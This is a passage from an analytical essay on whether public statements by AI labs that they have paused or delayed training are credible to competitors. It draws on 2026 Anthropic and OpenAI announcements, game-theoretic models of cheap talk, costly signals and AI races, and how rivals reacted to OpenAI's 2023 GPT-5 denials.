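The rule also leaves room for interpretation. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models do. The two-week period starts when training ends, but developers can usually test partly trained versions before then, and a strict rule would have to specify whether researchers may use those. If Anthropic would spend most of the two weeks testing a new model anyway, it gives up even less.

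Along with the delay and the wait, Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical staff. Moving engineers off products is a sacrifice for a company in a close race, and harder to fake than a statement of values. It is less clear how many of the transfers were new. In September, 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability teams after incidents with its own models in the summer. If the two figures include some of the same people, the November announcement partly described transfers that Anthropic had already made.

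The same article reported that Anthropic had frozen the set-up of some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. This stoppage was much like OpenAI's in August but attracted far less notice. "Non-essential" is vaguer than anything in OpenAI's post, because a lab can classify any run it wants to continue as essential.

### The delayed run

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training to strengthen its security and improve the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

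The dates are only approximate. If Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November, a start on 1 January would make the delay six weeks, and a start at the end of January would make it ten. Some of the delay had probably passed by the time the public heard about it on 30 November.

Amodei called the delay a significant concession, but investors did not seem to mind it. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it is one day's trading in a newly listed company and the essay covered much besides the delay. But if shareholders had expected a six-week delay to make Anthropic lose its position, the price would more likely have fallen.

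### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks substantial because US labs lead one another by only a "few months". If that means two months, Anthropic would give up about two-thirds of its lead over the next US lab, and if it means four, about a third. It would give up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, who he estimated were 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks is also long enough to lose first place, since the top position on Artificial Analysis' index had just changed twice in three weeks.

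Those fractions are upper limits, because they assume the finished model will arrive six weeks late. Anthropic could shorten the later stages of training. Its researchers will also have had six more weeks to improve the design of the run, so the model may be better than the one they would have started in November. If that recovers two of the six weeks, the net loss is four weeks, or a bit less than a third of a three-month lead.

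The loss could be larger if each model helps to build the next, because a late model would then make its successors late too. Amodei fears the same feedback in the opposite direction, where each model speeds up the next.

The six-week delay looks much smaller beside Anthropic's rate of progress. If METR is right that the company is moving twice as fast as a year earlier, it now covers in one year what would have taken 104 weeks at the old speed. Even if all progress stopped during the delay, which is unrealistic, Anthropic would still cover 92 of those weeks, nearly 1.8 times its earlier pace. It would need almost nine delays of this length to gain the one extra year that Amodei gave in September as the lower end of what he hoped for.

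OpenAI's pauses were smaller by the same measure. The two weeks in August and 11 days in September total 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead, even if each day of pause delayed the next model by a full day. But OpenAI interrupted work already under way, and the 25 days exclude the hold on its largest run, which may have lasted longer than both pauses together. KSL's report on the October restart does not mention that run, and without the dates of the hold, nobody outside OpenAI can say which of the two companies gave up more.

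### Compared with "we are not training GPT-5"

The 2026 statements are far more precise than Altman's 2023 answer at MIT, which identified a model only by name. OpenAI described a kind of work, reinforcement learning on its latest or most capable models, so selling the result under another name would not change whether OpenAI had stopped. Both companies also gave safety as the reason, which Altman had not done.

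Anthropic's wording is still slightly weak, because the delay applies to its "next" model. The company could begin pretraining a different model in December, perhaps a smaller one or one meant only for research, and say that the next model was still delayed. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this. "Most capable" in OpenAI's September statement has a similar problem, because OpenAI decided which models counted.

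Altman's Senate testimony was more useful to competitors for planning than anything OpenAI announced in 2026, because it told them that GPT-5 would not be in training for the next six months. OpenAI disclosed the August pause after it had ended, and the September pause some days after it began, with no end date. Anthropic's announcement gave about a month's notice of the earliest possible start. A company that needs months to plan a training run can't do much with the 2026 announcements.

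The two companies also restricted different kinds of training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August without mentioning pretraining, and when it announced the restart in October, it again referred to reinforcement learning and internal use. Anthropic delayed pretraining but not reinforcement learning on models it had already pretrained. Each lab could therefore have kept its promise while continuing to improve its models through the other kind of training. Neither statement covered the small-scale experiments that prepare for a large run, and neither did OpenAI's denials in 2023.

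The companies also did not say how they used their chips during the pause. A lab pays for its computing whether or not a particular training run goes ahead, so it has good reason to use the chips for something else. It could run more safety tests, as both companies said they wanted to do, try out ideas for the next model, or serve more customers. For a company as short of chips as OpenAI was in 2023, a pause in training could bring in money by freeing chips to serve customers. A competitor would learn more from how much computing went to each purpose than from the dates of the pause.

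## When a competitor should believe a statement of restraint

When a lab says it has stopped training, its competitors usually can't check the claim at first. They have to judge how likely it is to be true, and then decide whether to change their own plans. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with examples from hiring, bargaining and finance. Their results apply fairly well to AI labs, although some of their assumptions do not.

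### When words carry no information

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can be informative. Talk has no direct effect on the speaker, but the listener acts on it, and the speaker usually cares how the listener acts. A sensible listener therefore starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and asks why the speaker would want them believed.

In the simplest example, a firm has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an easier one that suits a less able worker. If a worker would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability and the firm can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim to be able and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

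A lab that talks to a competitor is often in Sally's second situation. Suppose the competitor will slow down if it thinks the lab has stopped training. A lab that has stopped would welcome this because it is less likely to be overtaken, and a lab that is still training would welcome it because its lead would grow. Both will say they have stopped, so the statement carries no information. This hurts the honest lab most, because it can't say anything that a dishonest lab wouldn't also say.

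Farrell and Rabin use two tests for whether to believe a message. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said, which matters for promises.

In the earlier example, each lab values a joint stop at 3, training while the other stops at 2, and both training at 1. The statement "We will stop" is self-committing, because a lab that expects the other to stop does better by stopping too. It is not self-signalling, because a lab that secretly plans to train also prefers the other to stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that nobody should believe the message in a game like this. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal, and they note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.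 If training while the other stops were worth 4 instead of 2, the statement would be neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

Farrell and Rabin also discuss two firms that dominate a market, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker profits if its rival cuts output for even one period, whether or not it keeps its own promise. The offer is more credible if cheating would set off a price war worse than the original competition. For AI labs, the equivalent would be a race more damaging than the present one. Antitrust law discourages such conversations about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think it is right to treat them as a serious matter.

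Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information, provided the message is vague. The speaker in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

Suppose a lab's next model is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 12 months, and the lab wants its competitor to expect it one month later than the true date. Exact dates would be useless, because the competitor would subtract a month and the lab would add another to compensate. But the lab can credibly say whether the model will arrive within four months or later. The competitor then plans for the middle of the stated range, either month two or month eight.

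If a lab says its model will arrive "within four months", the competitor expects it in two months, and if the lab says "later", the competitor expects it in eight. A lab that wants to exaggerate the wait by one month will then tell the truth. If its model is three months away, it wants the competitor to expect four, which is closer to two than to eight, so it says "within four months". If its model is five months away, it wants the competitor to expect six, which is closer to eight, so it says "later". If the lab wanted to exaggerate by two months, the dividing line between the two statements would fall from four months to two. If it wanted to exaggerate by three months, nothing it said about timing would be credible.

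By this reasoning, the vagueness of Altman's "won't for some time" at MIT is not a reason to disbelieve it, since a vague answer may be all that a speaker with mixed motives can credibly give. In the model, however, the listener knows how much the speaker wants to exaggerate, whereas a competitor can only guess.

### How far a statement should move a belief

A competitor can put its judgement into numbers. Let *p* be the probability it gave, before the statement, to the lab having stopped. Let *q* be the chance that a lab still training would say it had stopped. If a lab that really has stopped always says so, the competitor's belief after the statement should be

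*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 0.3, then out of 100 labs in this position, 30 have stopped and 70 are still training. All 30 that have stopped make the statement. If *q* is 1, the other 70 make it too, and a competitor's belief that a given lab has stopped stays at 0.30. If *q* is 0.5, 35 of the 70 make it, and the belief rises to 0.46 (30 of 65). If *q* is 0.1, only seven of them make it, and the belief rises to 0.81 (30 of 37). The less likely a lab that is still training would be to make the statement, the stronger the statement is as evidence.

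*q* includes both the chance that a lab would lie and the chance that a lab doing what the competitor fears could still make the statement truthfully. An oath like the one Altman took before the Senate makes a lie much less likely, but a lab can still make the statement truthfully if it later sells the model under another name. If no lab would lie under oath but three in ten of those still training had such a loophole, *q* would be 0.3 and the belief would reach only 0.59. Reducing both parts of *q* takes precise wording as well as penalties for lying.

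*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two extremes that economists have modeled. In cheap talk, a speaker can lie freely, while in verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Labs are somewhere in between. They can lie, but a senator may ask the question again, employees may leak the truth, and investors may sue.

Past behaviour is another guide to *q*. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals intent only if it reliably accompanies ethical behaviour. Checking this for statements of restraint would require a record of what labs were doing when they said they had stopped. That record is short, and the statements in it differ so much in wording that a competitor could easily defend any *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, which would put its belief anywhere from 0.81 down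 to 0.46.

The formula also assumes that a lab which has stopped always announces it. OpenAI did not disclose its two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 until it was over. If only half of the labs that had stopped said so promptly, a statement with *q* at 0.1 would raise the competitor's belief that the lab has stopped to 0.68 instead of 0.81. Silence would also be weaker evidence that the lab is training, lowering the belief from 0.30 to 0.19 instead of to zero.

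### Two competitors who hear the same words

How a competitor should act on its belief depends on why it would speed up. A defensive competitor would speed up because it fears being left behind. Suppose it gains 2 by speeding up if the leader is training, and loses 1 if the leader has stopped, because it has spent money and taken risks for nothing. If *b* is the probability it assigns to the leader having stopped, the expected value of speeding up is 2(1 − *b*) − *b*, which is positive when *b* is below 2/3.

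An opportunistic competitor wants to overtake the leader. It gains 2 by speeding up if the leader has stopped and loses 1 if the leader is still training, since it would spend heavily and still come second. If it assigns probability *b* to the leader having stopped, its expected gain from speeding up is 2*b* − (1 − *b*), so it speeds up when *b* is above 1/3.

| Chance that a lab still training would say it had stopped | Belief after the statement | Defensive competitor | Opportunistic competitor |
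|---|---|---|---|
| No statement made (belief unchanged) | 0.30 | Speeds up | Keeps its pace |
| 1 | 0.30 | Speeds up | Keeps its pace |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | Speeds up | Speeds up |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | Keeps its pace | Speeds up |

A convincing statement calms a defensive competitor but spurs an opportunistic one. A half-convincing statement is worse, because the defensive competitor still doesn't trust it and the opportunistic one already sees a chance to get ahead. With these payoffs, both happen for any *q* between about 0.21 and 0.86, so a lab that wants a calmer race could do harm with a vague announcement.

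The result depends on the loss from speeding up by mistake being small relative to the possible gain. If each competitor gained only 1 from guessing right and lost 2 from guessing wrong, the thresholds would swap. The defensive competitor would speed up only below 1/3 and the opportunistic one only above 2/3, so neither would speed up at a belief of 0.46. A shortage of chips, or anything else that makes speeding up by mistake more damaging, has this effect.

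Some of the people behind the atomic bomb supported it because they feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. But a German announcement in 1942 that work had stopped would hardly have changed his mind, because Germany would have had good reason to make it even while building a bomb.

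An opportunistic competitor will speed up if it hears that the leading lab has stopped. The leader therefore gains nothing by telling it about a pause, whether or not the pause is real. A leader that announces one anyway must either misjudge its competitor or be speaking mainly to somebody else. This makes the announcement easier to believe than one that would make the competitor slow down.

A competitor can also keep its own pace with less confidence in a statement if it would quickly detect a false one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraint between countries, argues that reciprocal restraint works only if each side can act in time when the other secretly advances. Suppose the defensive competitor expects to discover a false statement early enough to recover most of the lost ground, so that speeding up at once gains it only 0.5 instead of 2. Because it would lose less by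 wrongly believing the leader, its threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and a statement that raises its belief to 0.46 is enough to keep it at its own pace.

### Paying to be believed

A lab can make its statement more convincing by giving something up. In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report to which Altman objected, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it goes back on its word. It described four kinds:

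- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building facilities for testing and evaluation.
- Installment costs come later, as with continuing verification or accounting for the use of chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover some of them over time depending on what it does, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

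CSET's general definition of a costly signal best fits tying hands, where the sender incurs a cost only if it breaks its word. A sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its word, so these costs are informative only if a sincere sender is more willing to bear them than an insincere one.

A competitor should believe a statement of restraint when the lab backs it with an action that only a sincere lab would find worthwhile. A sacrifice that is equally large for sincere and insincere labs often fails this test. Suppose being believed is worth 3 to a lab that has stopped training larger models, and 4 to a lab still training them, which can use the time to extend its lead. If backing the statement means giving up something worth 2, both labs will do it. Raising the sacrifice to 3.5 makes matters worse, because only the insincere lab will still make it. The insincere lab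 has to lose more than the sincere one. Letting an inspector into its data centre might lose the stopped lab 1 in privacy and the other lab 5, because the inspector would see the training run. Only the stopped lab would then accept the visit.

CSET applied its scheme to AI companies in a case study on the release of large language models. Anthropic had held back the first Claude until a rival released something similar. CSET treated this decision as a signal with installment costs, because Anthropic lost income over time that it never recovered. CSET thought the decision showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off.

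Anthropic's decision to hold back a model in 2022 suggests that it cared about more than revenue, since a company that cared only about revenue would probably have launched a product that could have led a new market. But there may also have been more ordinary reasons, since such a small company might have struggled to serve millions of users. The decision was also a poor signal to competitors at the time, because most of them did not know the model existed. A competitor that did know had reason to worry more about Anthropic's unreleased work, because it had learned that Anthropic could build a strong model and keep it private.

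CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may judge the costs of a signal differently from governments or from firms in other countries. A start-up that could run out of money might see a six-week delay as a serious loss, while a company the size of Google might see it as ordinary scheduling.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) tests the same four kinds of signal on the harder problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Restraint in the paper means that a country does not exploit such AI once it has it, and the paper sets aside proposals not to build it. Its conclusions apply to labs only by analogy.

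Patell and Guest find that sunk and installment costs would fail in the worst case, in which everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. An aggressive government would gain even more from being trusted than a peaceful one, so it would accept the same costs and wait. Tying hands could work in principle, but the damage to the country's reputation from breaking its word would have to outweigh everything it could gain by doing so, and a country that powerful might stop caring what others thought. They consider reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They concede that such arrangements are unfamiliar and that the sums might never be large enough.

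A signal sent today may be a poor guide to later conduct for two reasons. The sender may become so much stronger that its old incentives no longer matter, or its intentions may change because different people take charge or the same people change their minds. The second problem has already occurred at AI labs. By spring 2026, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause and OpenAI had dropped its promise to step aside, though both companies may have been sincere when they made those promises.

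Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make breaking the promise impossible. A lab could do something similar on a small scale by renting the cluster it had reserved for its next run to someone else until the pause ends. A competitor would still have to rule out a second, unknown cluster, and Patell and Guest note that showing there are no hidden systems could require fairly intrusive tracking of computing.

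For a six-week or six-month pause, the worst case is probably too pessimistic. Patell and Guest themselves find restraint more feasible when the other side is uncertain about both the danger and the sender's intentions. The other side then needs only enough reassurance to hold off acting until the situation changes. A lab that has paused for six weeks doesn't have to prove what it will do in ten years. It also remains subject to courts, customers and competitors who will deal with it again.

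### One message, several audiences

The audiences for a public statement of restraint may want to hear different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less so. In one example, a firm speaks to both the capital market and a rival thinking of entering its market. The firm would always like to discourage the rival, so the rival can't trust what it says in private. But if the firm cares more about dealing honestly with the capital market than about discouraging the rival, its public statements can be informative to the rival too.

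The same can happen even when neither audience could trust a statement made to it alone. Suppose a lab always wants its competitor to think it has stopped training larger models. Telling the competitor the truth instead of a lie is worth 2 to a lab that has stopped and −2 to a lab still training. Suppose the lab also always wants its investors to think it is training, because they like progress. Telling investors the truth instead of a lie is worth −1 to a lab that has stopped and 3 to a lab still training.

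Neither the competitor nor the investors should believe what the lab tells them in private, but in public it has to give both the same answer. Adding the value of honesty with the competitor to its value with investors gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the lab that has stopped and −2 + 3 = 1 for the lab still training, so both tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. If investors cared less, so that telling them the truth was worth only 1 to the lab still training, its total would be −2 + 1 = −1 and it would lie to both audiences.

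Competitors can also lose trust in a lab's statements when investors are listening. Two labs might both want to slow down and be willing to tell each other so honestly in private. But if investors would severely punish either lab for admitting a pause, a lab that had stopped might deny it in public, and the other could no longer rely on its public statements. Private talks would avoid this problem but would raise antitrust concerns.

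Two audiences can discipline a speaker only if it can't tell each of them what it wants to hear. Anthropic made its 2023 pitch to investors in private, so the investors and the people who believed in its restraint had no single public message to hold it to.

For a public statement to be more credible than a private one, its audiences must also want different things. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its November 2026 delay. If investors now welcome such announcements, or at least don't mind them, a lab has less to lose by falsely claiming to have paused. Governments and the public may well approve too. A competitor should then give less weight to the fact that a statement was public, unless being caught in a false claim would seriously harm the lab.

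Farrell and Gibbons's model has only two possible states of the world, leaves out reputation, and assumes that neither audience cares what the other does. A competitor does care whether investors give a rival another $10 billion. Still, the basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that senders in a laboratory version of the game conveyed more information where the theory allowed honest talk than where it predicted only noise. Adding a second audience changed what the sender told the first. The participants were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for what any AI lab will say.

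### Whether better information makes a race safer

A true statement of restraint may not make the race safer, even if competitors believe it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

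A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. *e* measures enmity. At 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. A large *μ* means ability matters more than taking risks with safety.

They compare three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

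| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having no team know any team's capability, including its own, is never the most dangerous case and is usually much the safest. Armstrong and colleagues explain that full information is dangerous when the top two teams are close, because the leader can see this and cuts back on safety to stay ahead. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and ability counts for less, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

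A statement of restraint could therefore do harm by revealing that two labs are close. A leader that announces a pause also tells a close competitor that the gap is about to shrink. But teams in the model can't pause, and each makes a single choice about safety without ever seeing what the others did. The best team also always wins in the model, which makes small gaps extremely important.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager criticised that last assumption and replaced it with one that allows for luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if the decisiveness parameter is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10.

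Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, and publicly known capabilities are safer than privately known ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if the technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is clearer how effort turns into success. Larger language models fit that description, so revealing capabilities may make the race to build them more dangerous, although GPT-4.5 showed that a great deal of computing can still produce a disappointing model.

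A lab's statement does not make private information public in the sense these models use, because the states in them learn true capabilities directly and nobody chooses what to reveal. The models also treat capabilities as fixed and statistically independent, whereas real labs hire one another's researchers and read one another's papers. The models show what might happen after competitors had learned the truth, but not whether competitors would learn it from an announcement.

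*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. It finds more room for a mutual pause when the states are moderately uncertain whether anyone can build it, and when the winner's advantage is smaller. A lab that stopped because it doubted a bigger model would work might therefore reassure its competitors more than one that stopped because the model worked too well.

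A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to the decision that labs faced in 2026. In the model, two profit-maximising firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to a sprint, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A statement of restraint might matter most at these levels, because it could help the firms settle on pacing even if it proved nothing.

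In a pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up, while the leader may pause to let safety research or its rival catch up. So a competitor that speeds up after the leader pauses isn't necessarily distrustful or hostile, since it might slow down once it has caught up.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see the other's capability. They then let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before release, and find that pacing becomes harder to sustain because a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. They assume that hidden models earn no profits and pose no risk until release, which is too favorable to labs that use unreleased models in their own research. If a lab waits six months to release what it has built, a competitor that watches only releases will discover a broken promise six months late.

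## How competitors took the statements of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now headed his own lab, Inflection AI, appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, described Anthropic as trying to "lead from second place", reluctant to be the first to train or release anything. "That's not true," Suleyman said of the idea that Anthropic was leaving it to others to be first to train at scale. He then brought up Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. "Come on," he said, adding that it would be better if the labs were "all just straight about it".

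### What Suleyman meant

Suleyman may have meant that OpenAI was secretly training GPT-5. If so, he was almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI did not start its next big training run until the following spring. He may instead have meant that a denial about one model name was evasive, even if it was true. That complaint was fair, since OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4's successor for about five months. He offered no evidence for either claim, and after saying "Come on" he added "I don't know".

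Elsewhere in the interview, he described a "4.5" as the next step after GPT-4 and expected the difference to be enormous. He pointed out that GPT-4 had taken about five times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so half a version number could mean a very large increase in compute. A competitor who already expected a GPT-4.5 would have learned little from a denial about GPT-5.

Suleyman thought labs should publish their computing power instead. He said Inflection was training models on 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December, so anyone could work out roughly what it could train by the next summer. He wanted Google DeepMind to disclose how much computing power it was using for Gemini, its planned competitor to GPT-4. He also thought the law should require audits of the size of each lab's latest model.

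His figures don't fit together very well. He said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 chips a month, which would have brought it to 14,000 by December at most, unless it expected a very large delivery at the end. He also said it was training models bigger than GPT-4 and that, with the compute it had, its models would be 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. Transformer's estimate of 800,000 H100s for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's implies that GPT-4 would have needed about 8,000. With 6,000 chips, Inflection would have needed about a third longer than OpenAI just to match GPT-4's compute. With 22,000, it could have reached nearly three times GPT-4's compute in the same time, far short of the 100 times he predicted.

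Suleyman therefore seems to have exaggerated in the same conversation where he asked others to be honest. But his disclosures made the exaggeration easy to detect. Altman's denial contained no numbers, so nobody could have checked it the same way.

He also stood to gain if labs were judged by their chips. Inflection had about 40 employees and more than a billion dollars from investors, and it was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. The published model he boasted about beat GPT-3.5 and the first Claude on most public tests, but he did not claim that it beat GPT-4. Inflection's hardware was more impressive than its models, so it had good reason to advertise the hardware. Inflection would also have benefited from knowing how much compute Google was using.

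### Suleyman's own restraint

In the same interview, Suleyman said that his own company, Inflection, was not working on recursive self-improvement or on systems that act autonomously, because he had chosen a product that could be "extremely successful" without them. By his own account, then, Inflection gave up little by holding back. Competitors could check this statement no more easily than OpenAI's denial, since they could know how many chips a company had without knowing what its researchers were doing with them.

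Wiblin pressed Suleyman on whether his planned training runs would speed up a race that his new book said the world needed to slow down. Suleyman answered that the incentives to build these models were overwhelming and that the models would be built with or without him. When Wiblin asked, he agreed that this meant other labs would behave the same way if Inflection held back.

If he believed this, he had no reason to expect anyone to slow down because of OpenAI's denial either. The belief was convenient for someone about to begin a very large training run, and he gave no example of a lab that had held back and been ignored. But the belief helps explain why he answered the denial with impatience rather than alarm. Nothing he said suggests that Inflection's plans depended on whether Altman was telling the truth.

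He was suspicious of claims of restraint, but he also dismissed talk of training runs costing $10 billion, saying they were at least five years away. He may simply have distrusted most of what people in the industry said about future models.

### The end of "giant, giant models"

Altman also said at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending. This could have mattered more to competitors than his denial about GPT-5, because it was a forecast about which strategy would work for everyone and not only a statement about OpenAI's next model.

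VentureBeat largely took Altman's remark at face value, describing a field held back by rising costs and diminishing returns. It thought the cost of the chips needed to train and run large models was a major reason, although Altman had not directly mentioned it. Diminishing returns would be a reason for every lab to save its money. But if cost was the main obstacle, a richer company such as Google could take the remark as encouragement, because it could afford a training run that OpenAI could not.

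A suspicious competitor could have seen the remark as misdirection, meant to persuade others to stop building large models while OpenAI carried on. That would fit the 2022 email reproduced by Willison, in which Altman expressed an interest in making it harder for new efforts to raise money. Investors who believed that giant models had no future would have been less willing to fund a new company's giant training run.

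OpenAI's later conduct makes this suspicion more reasonable. Its team has said that it began the GPT-4.5 project at about the time Altman spoke, and OpenAI later described the model as its largest yet. Still, Altman was talking about the race to increase parameter counts, and OpenAI later made much of its progress by other means. He may have been honestly describing where he thought the field was going while his company prepared one more very large model. Apart from the email, which was about something else, there is no direct evidence that he meant to mislead anyone.

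Suspicion of hidden progress did spread outside the labs. In November 2023, The Decoder reported claims by the commentator Brian Roemmele that government agencies were already testing GPT-5 and that the model had "a small degree of self-awareness". He said his sources were people he knew well who had seen demonstrations. The Decoder noted that, if the rumours were true, Google's Gemini might have to compete with a more advanced GPT-5 at launch. The rumours were false, but they had spread despite OpenAI's denials. The last denial was five months old by then, so it could not rule out a model trained since.

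### What competitors did

Several competitors were expanding when OpenAI made its denials, and none is known to have stopped because of them. The table lists some of their main moves between April 2023 and March 2024.

| When | Competitor | What it did | What OpenAI had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic | Asked investors to fund a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day | First denials on 29 March and 13 April |
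| By 18 April 2023 | Elon Musk | Reportedly incorporated X.AI and bought thousands of Nvidia chips | MIT denial five days earlier |
| By 18 April 2023 | Amazon | Unveiled its Titan family of language models | MIT denial five days earlier |
| By 8 June 2023 | Google | Was developing Gemini at Google DeepMind, its newly merged AI lab | The day before, that it had a lot of work to do before GPT-5 |
| By September 2023 | Meta | Had released Llama 2 for anyone to download | In May, that it had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months |
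| September 2023 | Inflection | Had 6,000 H100s training models and expected 22,000 by December | In May, that it had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Released Claude 3 | In November, that it was working on GPT-5 |

Musk's conduct is the most striking, because he had just signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking labs to pause. Meyer reported that Musk was buying chips to build his own language model. Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would compete with ChatGPT, which he considered too "politically correct", with a "maximum truth-seeking" system called TruthGPT.

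Strictly speaking, Musk did not break the terms of the letter. A new company with no model could easily spend the six-month pause hiring people and installing chips without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Musk may have been sincerely worried about AI, but his signature is weak evidence of that, because the pause would have held back OpenAI while his new company caught up.

Altman's denial is very unlikely to be why Musk started X.AI. He would have had to found a company and buy thousands of scarce chips within five days, and he gave a different reason for wanting to compete. Amazon could not have built a family of models in that time either.

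Google had more time to react. On 8 June, eight weeks after the MIT event, The Decoder (2023) reported that Google DeepMind was developing Gemini for a wide range of products. Merging two research labs and planning a frontier model normally takes longer than eight weeks, and GPT-4 itself was reason enough to do both. Google could still have changed Gemini's size or schedule after hearing Altman, but its public conduct does not show whether it did.

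### Why the spending proves so little

Suleyman said "Come on", and Inflection kept expanding its cluster. The company's chip purchases may mean that he disbelieved OpenAI, but there are at least two other possible explanations, and the interview gives some support to both.

Inflection had probably ordered most of the chips before it heard the denials. Nvidia could not meet demand in 2023, so Inflection must have arranged well in advance for the 16,000 more H100s it expected within four months. Cancelling might have meant losing its place in the queue, so Inflection would have had good reason to take the chips whatever OpenAI was doing.

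Alternatively, Suleyman may have believed OpenAI's statement that it was not yet training a successor and, as an opportunistic competitor would, seen a chance to overtake it. With 22,000 chips, Inflection could have trained a model with nearly three times GPT-4's compute by the summer of 2024, when OpenAI had only recently started its next large run.

All three explanations lead to the same decision for Inflection. If OpenAI was secretly training GPT-5, Inflection needed the chips to keep up, and if OpenAI was telling the truth, Inflection could use them to get ahead. Even a convincing denial therefore gave Inflection no reason to change its plans.

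The chip shortage makes spending figures even harder to interpret. A competitor that wanted to speed up in April 2023 might have had to wait months for hardware, so its chip count could have stayed flat in the meantime. Another might have received a large delivery in May that it had ordered the previous autumn. Order dates would be more informative than delivery dates, and changes to orders would be better still. If a lab doubled or cancelled an order in the weeks after the MIT event, its internal records might show whether OpenAI's denial was the reason.

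It would also help to know whether a competitor used its existing chips differently. A lab that believed it had more time might have run extra safety tests or postponed a launch without cutting its spending. Outsiders would probably see only a slightly later release, which could have many other causes.

### Altman's quarrel with Helen Toner

There is better evidence that OpenAI's chief executive cared how outsiders judged a competitor's restraint. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board and was director of strategy at CSET, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023. Its case study on language models compared two signals, the system card on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay Claude, and was more favorable to Anthropic.

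Altman called Toner to say that the paper "could cause problems", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times report. She replied that the paper was merely academic but offered to write an apology to the board. He accepted the offer, then told OpenAI's executives by email that he had reprimanded her.

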